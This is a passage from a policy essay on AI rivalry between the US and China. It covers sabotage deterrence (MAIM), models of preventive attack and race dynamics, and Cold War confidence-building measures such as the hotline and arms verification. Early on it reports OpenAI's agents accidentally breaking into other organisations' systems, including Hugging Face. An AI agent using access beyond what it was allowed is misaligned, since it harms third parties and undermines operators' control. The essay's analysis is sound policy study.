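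Company reporting is probably the hardest of the four problems. A company that admits its agents broke into a foreign ministry may face lawsuits, lose customers and reveal how capable its unreleased models are. California sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, four months after the company had acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in. Two weeks before the lawsuit, Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategy at OpenAI, urged caution in talks with China. She said Americans should be "very aware" of what information they could expect in return for what they shared, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The warning is reasonable, since a detailed account of how agents broke in could help others do the same. But if OpenAI had another such accident, this time affecting a foreign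 government, it would have to supply much of the evidence that government needed.

A channel for accidents will not help with deliberate attacks. In early December, American officials told the New York Times that hackers linked to China had probably used an AI tool called Artex to break into several government systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. The Chinese embassy said that Beijing opposes hacking and accused others of spreading disinformation to smear China (HotNews.ro's *Sistemele informatice ale mai multor agenţii americane, sparte cu instrumente AI*). It was unclear how far the intruders had got, according to Enikos.gr's *Κινέζοι χάκερ «χτύπησαν» CIA και FBI με όπλο την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

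A government that ordered such an operation would have no reason to report it in advance. But if investigators discovered the operation, the government could use the channel to blame a runaway agent, and after the OpenAI cases that excuse would be believable. The other side would need to see the agent's records before accepting it, and in both countries those records may belong to a private company.

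## Could fear of a rival's superintelligence lead to an attack?

OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers by accident. A year earlier, three prominent Americans had argued that governments were likely to sabotage a rival's AI project if it came close to producing superintelligence. Such sabotage would be a *preventive attack*, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The attacker would be acting on a forecast about a technology nobody has built. RAND researchers who have studied the danger think war is unlikely, but covert sabotage is easier to imagine.

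### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to spend more on AI to stay ahead of China.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with sole possession of superintelligence would threaten every other state, because it could use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore try to stop the project, with anything from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. The paper argues that if every state expected this, none would dare to try for dominance.

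The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they want states to explain which steps would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres.

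Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) acknowledge in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act first, as countries have done against Iran's nuclear programme. It would therefore have to judge what a rival was trying to build and how soon the rival would succeed.

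### What both sides would have to agree on

MAIM can deter a country only if that country knows what would provoke an attack. The two sides would therefore need similar answers to at least three questions, and they could easily disagree about each.

| Question | Country building the AI | Country watching |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a bid for dominance? | "We use AI to speed up ordinary research" | "They have begun to automate research completely" |
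| How near is success? | Years away, after many more failures | Months away, so there is little time to act |
| Who caused a failed training run? | Foreign saboteurs | A fault in the builder's own software |

Critics have concentrated on the first question. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists a clearly communicated red line as one of the conditions for deterrence and concludes that MAIM in its present form does not meet those conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have drawn a red line at AI research that runs without people. They add that vague threats can also work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons,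 and no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

The example is only partly reassuring, because outsiders can see a power grid fail much more easily than they can see how a laboratory does its research. A Chinese analyst without METR's access to Anthropic could easily have mistaken the company's acceleration in 2026 for the start of fully automated research. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a country could also expand its computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

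Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr were more worried about the second question in their 2025 RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (quoted in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). They warned that neither side would know when the critical moment had come. Each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". During RYaN, KGB officers who expected no attack still sent Moscow alarming reports, which shows how this could happen.

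Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think most projections leave months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. The first point is fair, but a government that announced a policy of sabotage would give its rival a new reason to expect an attack, and perhaps to strike first.

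Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out the sabotage. A company may hesitate to start a project that someone is likely to wreck, even if it could never prove who did it. But they also suggest that early, limited sabotage could be used to warn a rival that it had crossed a line. The rival would understand the warning only if it recognised the sabotage and knew who was responsible. Identifying the source of the Hugging Face break-in took a week.

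The RAND critics also objected that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker would have easier options, because laboratories have weak security, the best chips depend on a fragile supply chain, and the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground.

The other objection was that a country which stopped its programme under threat would lose about as much as one whose programme was sabotaged, so it might as well continue. This seems too strong, because a country that stopped might persuade its rival to stop as well, and it would avoid the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a threat that failed to stop a project could slow it by forcing the builder to spend money on protection.

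### When an attack would look worthwhile

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) gives a more general account of when leaders might attack. Its four variables, as quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well different kinds of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. RAND also published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

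The danger of an attack is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind can still hope to catch up, so it has less reason to attack.

The study found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. This may be because, under its framework, leaders would attack only if they believed both that AGI would permanently leave them at the mercy of an enemy committed to their destruction and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

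An invented calculation shows how much depends on these beliefs. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will gain decisive power if nobody stops it, *s* the chance that an attack would stop it, *L* the loss if the rival succeeded, and *C* the loss from attacking. Attacking is worthwhile when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 100, *s* is 0.3 and *C* is 15, that means when *p* is above 50%. Two advisers could accept those three values and still give opposite advice because they disagree about *p*, which neither can check. One puts *p* at 20%, expects a benefit of 6 and recommends waiting, while the other puts it at 60%, expects a benefit of 18 and recommends attacking.

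Changing the other numbers moves the threshold a long way.

| Situation | *s* | *C* | Attack pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.3 | 15 | 50% |
| Rival spreads its data centres out | 0.2 | 15 | 75% |
| Attacker uses covert sabotage | 0.1 | 3 | 30% |
| Attacker already has AGI | 0.6 | 10 | 17% |
| Attack carries a 2% risk of a nuclear war costing 1,000 | 0.3 | 35 | No value of *p* |

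In the last case, even certainty that the rival would gain decisive power could not justify the attack. Covert sabotage looks more tempting because the attacker would expect to lose little and may hope to escape blame. But a 0.5% risk of leading to the same nuclear war would raise sabotage's expected loss from 3 to 8 and its threshold from 30% to 80%. A government's choice could therefore depend on whether anyone included that small risk in the calculation.

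Burdette and Demelash also judged that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, as the row for an attacker that already has AGI illustrates. One possible reason is that AGI might improve the attacker's weapons and defences, making success more likely and retaliation less damaging. Leaders of the country that is behind may therefore have good reason to fear an attack by the country that is ahead, although discussions of MAIM usually concentrate on the lagging country as the attacker.

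The formula also leaves out the possibility that an attack might only delay a project, or might make a rival want dominance when it had not before. As with Perle's argument for building up arms when in doubt, ignoring the rival's reaction would make attacking look too attractive.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put rough odds on MAIM, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimated a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He estimated a 60% chance that, if China did expect this, its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

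His figures also imply a 17% chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down. This does not necessarily conflict with RAND's much less alarming finding, because Delaney counted cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missile strikes. His numbers are personal judgements, and a modest change in each would alter the result considerably. If all three were 80%, for example, the chance that MAIM would work as described would be 51%.

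### Would nuclear weapons still protect a country that fell behind?

The loss from coming second would be greatest if superintelligence made nuclear deterrence useless. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or make missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. James Fearon explains why he doubts both in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

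He argues that a country could escape retaliation only by destroying virtually all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or building a nearly perfect defence. Either would need thousands of pieces of equipment to work together the first time, and nobody could test this realistically beforehand. Meanwhile, the rival could add decoys, choose its routes of attack at random, or smuggle bombs into the country in advance.

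If a country has 300 warheads and an AI-guided attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 5%, and on average three would survive. The 5% figure assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', but one flaw in a command system might disable many of them at once. To reduce that risk, Fearon proposes isolating command systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

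Fearon cites North Korea as evidence that economic power cannot overcome nuclear deterrence. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. By the same reasoning, a country that became enormously rich through AGI still could not safely conquer China or the United States. Fearon thinks a more serious danger is that AGI could help terrorists and other small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

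His argument is persuasive about invasion, but it doesn't cover everything a country might fear. He accepts that AGI could help China attack American forces early in a war over Taiwan. He also thinks that if AGI made a nuclear first strike seem more likely to succeed, each side might fear the other more during a crisis. Countermeasures would take time, and a country that expected its deterrent to fail before they were ready could still be tempted to act.

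Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AGI to do, regardless of what it can actually do. The history of SDI supports both arguments. Soviet fear of unproven weapons helped prevent a deal at Reykjavik, but growing confidence in countermeasures probably made the dispute easier to set aside.

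Mueller also warns Americans not to assume that China wants to stop them. China's leaders might prefer to let American companies make the expensive discoveries and then copy them, in which case an attack would harm China's own plans. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mazarr adds that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Americans who expect the race to have one decisive finish may therefore be mirror imaging when they assume that Beijing does too.

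This gives the leading country a reason not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Mueller acknowledges that Washington would struggle to follow this advice, because AI companies are heard more widely and want to attract investors. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a related dilemma. Telling leaders how powerful AI could become may help them prepare, but RAND's findings suggest that leaders who believe it are also more likely to consider an attack.

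### Is a slow approach or a fast race more dangerous?

In two other chapters of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which part of the race is most dangerous. Kreps, a political scientist, fears a long period before AGI when states cannot tell what their rivals have achieved. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks moving quickly to AGI could be safer if governments could track each other's progress through published test results, energy use and other signs. AGI might then help leaders simulate a crisis and see how a rival would interpret their next move.

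Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on preparing for AGI, thinks speed itself is the danger. Competition encourages companies to neglect safety, and he notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax their safeguards if others do. Outside testers often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies once held some models back for many months.

Brundage worries that governments will be rushed. The superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up ways of talking in a crisis, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might strike on incomplete evidence. Automated forces might also respond to each other so quickly that fighting spread before anyone could stop it, which he calls a "flash war".

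Both authors want more openness, so they disagree less than they first appear to. Kreps's argument works only if a fast race is also visible. Anthropic's cuts to METR's public report show how competition makes it hard to combine speed with openness.

The missile gap also suggests that visibility matters more than speed, since satellite photographs resolved much of the uncertainty. But the satellites took years to develop, and a fast AI race might leave no time to find an equivalent. Brundage therefore has the better case as long as laboratories keep their most important work secret.

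Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since they wrote fits Brundage's timetable better. This faster pace may shorten the ambiguous period Kreps feared, but it also leaves governments less time to arrange the openness both want.

AGI might not reduce misunderstanding as much as Kreps hopes, either. The chatbot that reportedly misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo made American officials more certain of something false. Kreps accepts that leaders could treat an AI's forecasts as neutral truth even when those forecasts rest on mistaken assumptions. Two rival governments could also give their systems different evidence about each other and receive different warnings.

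### Is a hidden data centre a shield or a threat?

Some of MAIM's critics want countries to make their AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. Above all, Mazarr wants them to protect their AI industries and the rest of society against disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, so that the United States can avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. In the invented example, spreading data centres out raised the threshold for an attack from 50% to 75%.

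Supporters of MAIM are wary of protecting AI projects, because their proposal depends on those projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways that look like a drastic escalation. They write that a country that did so while refusing to negotiate would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

That conclusion could be badly wrong if the rivals had already threatened sabotage, because even a peaceful country would then have a good reason to protect its data centres. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a country is seeking dominance, and then sees it move its data centres underground. If 90% of countries seeking dominance would do this and only 20% of other countries would, the observer's estimate should rise to 82%. But if threats of sabotage would lead 70% of the other countries to do it too, the estimate should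 rise only to 56%.

Resilience has drawbacks as well. It would slow companies down, and they might refuse to pay for it. It would also protect a country that really was seeking dominance. Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could take control. If he is wrong, his strategy would leave rivals with fewer ways to stop a dangerous project. His advice to avoid falling behind could also sustain the race, since a nervous government might not feel safe unless it was well ahead.

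### Models of the race

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others do, can show when fear makes both sides go faster than either would like. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once between a careful pace and an accelerated one, without seeing the other's choice. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because the risk of catastrophe rises. If they choose the same pace, each is equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half.

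Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 16.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff if *c* = 10 | Own payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate | Careful | 66 | 46 |
| Careful | Accelerate | 34 | 14 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

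If *c* is 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when both could have had 60. If *c* is 30, each does best by matching the other, so a careful pace can last if both expect it to.

The model assumes that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way. Without that assumption, they can end up in a race that neither wanted. Suppose both privately put *c* at 30, but each thinks the other puts it at 10. Each will expect the other to accelerate and will therefore accelerate too, so both receive 30 instead of 60. With these numbers, a country should choose the careful pace only if it is more than about 53% sure that its rival will do the same.

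Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any of them. Countries find it easier to keep a careful pace when steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. Suppose *c* is 10 again, and a country gains 1 more in each round by being careful than by accelerating alone. If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, mutual caution can last only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 14%. Believing that AGI is close can therefore undermine restraint even if nobody's aims have changed.

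Other models give different results on repetition and openness. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds growing shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

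In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), several teams decide how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Hostility between teams increases the danger, and so can knowing more about each other's capabilities. For example, a team that learns it is almost level with a competitor may take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. However, Abraham and colleagues cite work by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) showing that changes in what competitors know can promote cooperation.

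The modellers chose the payoffs, so these results don't forecast what the United States or China will do. They do suggest that the kind of information rivals share matters. News that a competitor is close behind may speed up a race, while evidence that it is keeping to a careful pace may slow it. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries would need ways to check each other's commitments before they could rely on such restraint. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control could provide those checks.

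## Arms-control measures that reduced misreading

Vaynman and Volpe compare AI with weapons that governments have managed to limit. The Cold War rivals also developed *confidence-building measures*, which are notices, rules of conduct and visits that make peaceful behaviour easier to recognise. Several worked well, but each usually reduced only one kind of misreading.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Khrushchev could take half a day to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose a teletype over a telephone because they feared hasty replies and bad translations, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017).

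The leaders first used the link in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days. The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin that he was sending aircraft to investigate, as Soviet officers might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

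Another exchange cleared up a mistake on only one side. Soviet newspapers had accused American aircraft of taking part in the fighting, and Johnson complained to Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials then asked their own ships in the Mediterranean, which had seen no sign of American involvement, and the newspapers dropped the charge. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, so American diplomats kept rebutting it.

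The hotline could also carry threats. On 10 June Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take action, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson made no threat in return and reported that Israel was about to stop. The hotline was so fast that Soviet leaders had to decide without information they wanted. Moscow had told a KGB officer to find out over lunch how the Americans would respond if Soviet forces intervened, but the two leaders finished their exchange before the lunch.

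Moscow did not use the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when it might have done more good. Simon and Simon conclude that Soviet leaders treated it as one diplomatic channel among many. Even when a message arrives quickly, the reader must still decide whether to believe it.

A link is also useless if nobody answers. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone with authority in Beijing. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Beijing may have meant the refusal as a protest, but an American planner could have read it as confusion or military preparation. The AI incident channel agreed in 2026 could fail in the same way.

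### Rules for ships and exercises

A warship's crew may be unable to tell a mock attack from a real one until someone fires. American and Soviet crews had long harassed each other at sea, and in May 1972 their governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements* traces the talks back to an American proposal in 1968. The agreement bars warships from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships, and in 1973 the two sides extended this ban to cover mock attacks on civilian ships. Each country also promises to announce dangerous activities, usually three to five days ahead, and to send complaints through naval attachés.

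The annual review meetings under the Incidents at Sea agreement may have mattered as much as its rules. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the *Harlan County* to watch a Soviet naval exercise and complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had harassed it eight times. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and the Americans went to Moscow. Their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*).

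John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when American officers raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans, in turn, had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had little sympathy for the Soviet Navy, so his praise is good evidence that the meetings worked, though Winkler doesn't count incidents before and after the agreement.

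The agreement does not restrain a government that wants to intimidate another. In April 2016, with the rules still in force, two Russian attack aircraft flew low and close past an American destroyer in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The rules still help a captain interpret such a pass, because a crew that breaks a well-known rule is less likely to have done so by accident.

Armies had a similar problem with exercises, which can hide preparations for an invasion. In September 1986, 35 countries agreed in Stockholm to give 42 days' notice of any exercise in Europe with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They had to invite observers to those with 17,000 troops or more. A suspicious country could also demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse. Accepting these inspections was a large concession from Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* had predicted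 that Soviet officials would resist inspections of suspicious activities because they considered such inspections espionage. American officers carried out the first inspection under the agreement near Minsk in August 1987.

The Stockholm rules would not have covered a command-post exercise such as Able Archer. They also exempted alerts that came as a surprise to the troops taking part, and later agreements kept that exemption. In February 2014 Russia announced and began a surprise exercise with about 150,000 troops on the same day, while its soldiers were preparing to seize Crimea. The rules made ordinary exercises less alarming, but a government planning an attack could still use the exemption to hide its preparations.

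### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The two superpowers also needed a way to discuss suspected cheating, so after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972, they set up the Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately in Geneva. It could resolve some suspicions. In 1973, for example, American satellites photographed unfamiliar silos at Soviet missile bases. Soviet officials said the silos were for controlling launches, not for extra missiles, and later intelligence supported this explanation.

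In July 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Under the ABM Treaty, each country could build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country might guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

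Soviet officials said that the Krasnoyarsk radar would track objects in space. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* cites a secret American report from 1984, obtained by The Washington Times, which judged the radar incapable of tracking space launches. American hardliners thought the radar showed that Moscow was preparing to fight a nuclear war. But *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* describes British and American officials who thought its most likely purpose was early warning, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argued that it filled the last gap in Soviet coverage.

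These less alarmed readers were right. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) quotes two former Soviet arms-control experts, who explained that using a permitted site in the far north would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure. The defence minister and the general staff chose the inland site mainly to save money. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty, as the United States said, but those who saw the radar as part of a missile defence misunderstood the reason.

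American officials raised the radar in the commission and elsewhere for more than five years. Richard Perle, by then at the Pentagon, called the commission a technical forum for dealing with ambiguities, but said, "The problem is violations." He had a point, because the radar's location was not in doubt. Its purpose was still uncertain, however, and a truthful Soviet answer could have eased the greater fear while confirming the lesser offence, whereas the cover story did neither.

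Soviet officials knew that their legal case was weak. Katayev (1986), a Central Committee adviser, wrote in an internal note that the radar did contradict the treaty. In November 1987 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and five colleagues still recommended countercharges about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In their memorandum, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (George Washington University), they treated dismantling the Soviet radar as a last resort. They suggested leaving the other American accusations to the commission and keeping them out of the coming summit.

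Shevardnadze publicly admitted the violation in October 1989, comparing the radar's size to that of an Egyptian pyramid. He implied that the military had misled the civilian leaders. That may have been true at first, but Katayev had written his note almost three years earlier. The Americans had refused to conclude new agreements on strategic weapons while the radar stood (FAS (1988)). The commission had provided a place to complain, but political pressure and Gorbachev's wish for a treaty settled the matter.

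### Measuring the rock

In another dispute, American and Soviet scientists could measure much of what their governments were arguing about. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. They estimated the power of each explosion from its seismic waves, using methods calibrated on tests in Nevada. However, the old, cold rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less of the waves than the hotter rock under Nevada, so the same bomb looks bigger when tested in Kazakhstan. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* confirmed that this bias was large.

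A small correction for the rock greatly changes the estimate of explosive power because magnitude is a logarithmic scale. Suppose that a tenfold increase in explosive power adds 0.75 to the magnitude, and that the Kazakh rock adds 0.35. An analyst who ignored the rock would overestimate the power by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and would mistake a legal test of 150 kilotons for an illegal one of about 440.

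In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. American scientists were recording in Kazakhstan by July. The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, and when it resumed in 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its explosions. The stations therefore recorded no Soviet explosions, but they did gather data on the rock, which the scientists most needed to understand.

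In their history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko say it helped restart stalled negotiations, as did the finding that the accusations of oversized tests were mistaken. Gorbachev's new openness to inspection must also have helped, since earlier Soviet leaders would hardly have let the Americans in. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

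The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, distinguished between how accurately seismologists could measure an explosion and whether the Soviet Union had obeyed the treaty. Shared measurements could answer the first question and narrow disagreement about the second. The visits to Soviet biological laboratories were less successful, partly because no instrument could measure a laboratory's purpose.

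### What an inspection gives away

Governments often refuse more inspections, even though both sides can save money by limiting their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) explain that an inspection must reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but the same information may help an enemy attack it. If no level of openness both satisfies the inspectors and leaves the host safe, the two sides cannot agree, even when both would prefer fewer weapons.

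Suppose a country keeps missiles at ten secret sites and might be hiding a forbidden weapon at one of them. If it is, inspectors who visit six sites at random have a 60% chance of finding the weapon. But they also learn where those six sites are, and the country needs at least four secret sites to be sure of retaliating after an attack, so it can't allow more than six visits. If its rival insists on an 80% chance of catching a violation, which would take eight visits, no agreement is possible. If the country could move its missiles after each visit, inspectors could see all ten sites without learning where the missiles went.

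Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had reason to fear that inspectors would spy on it. American officials told reporters in 1999 that US spies had worked under cover on United Nations inspection teams there.

### Why AI is especially hard to control

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it combines two problems. Its civilian and military uses look alike, so inspectors would have to look closely to tell them apart. AI is also spreading through the whole economy and the armed forces, so a close inspection would expose much more than the activity in question. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the host's tanks or financial system, but to check a general-purpose AI model,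 they might need its code, its training data and details of how the armed forces use it.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl adds in his reply to Sisson that even among weapons, an observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. They point out that governments have made similar technologies look different before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground. The silos were meant to protect the missiles, but they also helped observers tell missiles from satellite launchers.

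Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI more visible. Its members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or keep them on separate networks. Auditors would check these features, and countries outside the cartel would have to adopt them before they could buy advanced military AI. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports to countries that do not accept safeguards.

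Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because they could have lost $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets. AI companies that want military contracts would have a similar reason to accept the cartel's standards. Those that sell mostly to civilian customers would have less to gain.

A watermark would mainly identify systems that their owners were willing to declare. A crewless cargo ship without one could still carry missiles, and an army could remove the mark or use an ordinary civilian model, such as an open-weight one. Auditors would have to look for undeclared systems, which would again risk exposing secrets.

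Vaynman and Volpe recognise that the cartel could work only if cheating brought small, short-lived advantages and the rules did not reveal damaging company secrets. They also assumed in 2025 that major breakthroughs would remain fairly visible, an assumption that looks weaker given the secrecy around Anthropic's unreleased models. The proposal seems most useful for ships, aircraft and drones, where a distinctive design could stop a nervous crew from mistaking a civilian machine for a weapon. It would do little to show whether a data centre was training a dangerous model.

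### What could carry over to AI

Four more modest measures already exist or have detailed designs. They would inform different readers.

| Measure | Who would learn most | What they would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | Heads of government | The other leader also wants people to decide on nuclear use | How far AI shapes the advice leaders receive |
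| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Intelligence analysts | What experts on the other side mean by their terms | What either government would do in a crisis |
| Verification built into chips | Military planners | What registered computing centres had done | Work on unregistered chips |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Scientists and officials at home | How capable unreleased models are | Whatever the company removes from reports |

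In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rival government can probably believe this commitment, because neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war. For the same reason, the agreement reveals little about either country's aims. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian warns that AI could enter a nuclear decision at many points before anyone orders a launch. A planner would want to know about those earlier steps. Kahl proposes adding a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command systems. This would rule out something armed forces might want to do, but that also makes the promise harder to believe.

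Experts convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University met 14 times between October 2019 and June 2026 and published three reports on AI terms. Kahl and his Chinese counterparts have suggested several measures with Cold War precedents. Kahl would like the two armed forces to notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and to agree on ways to prove that a crisis message is not an AI forgery. Qi wants a channel used only to work out whether an anomaly is real, faked or spreading, without assigning blame. Each message would state when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how sure the sender was of its cause and any steps taken to contain it.

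A government may trust these experts to explain what a term means, but the experts cannot promise how their leaders will act. Unlike the seismologists, they also have nothing to measure together. Xiao proposes joint exercises and technical exchanges on safety testing in *Beyond the AI Race*, which would bring them closer to shared measurement.

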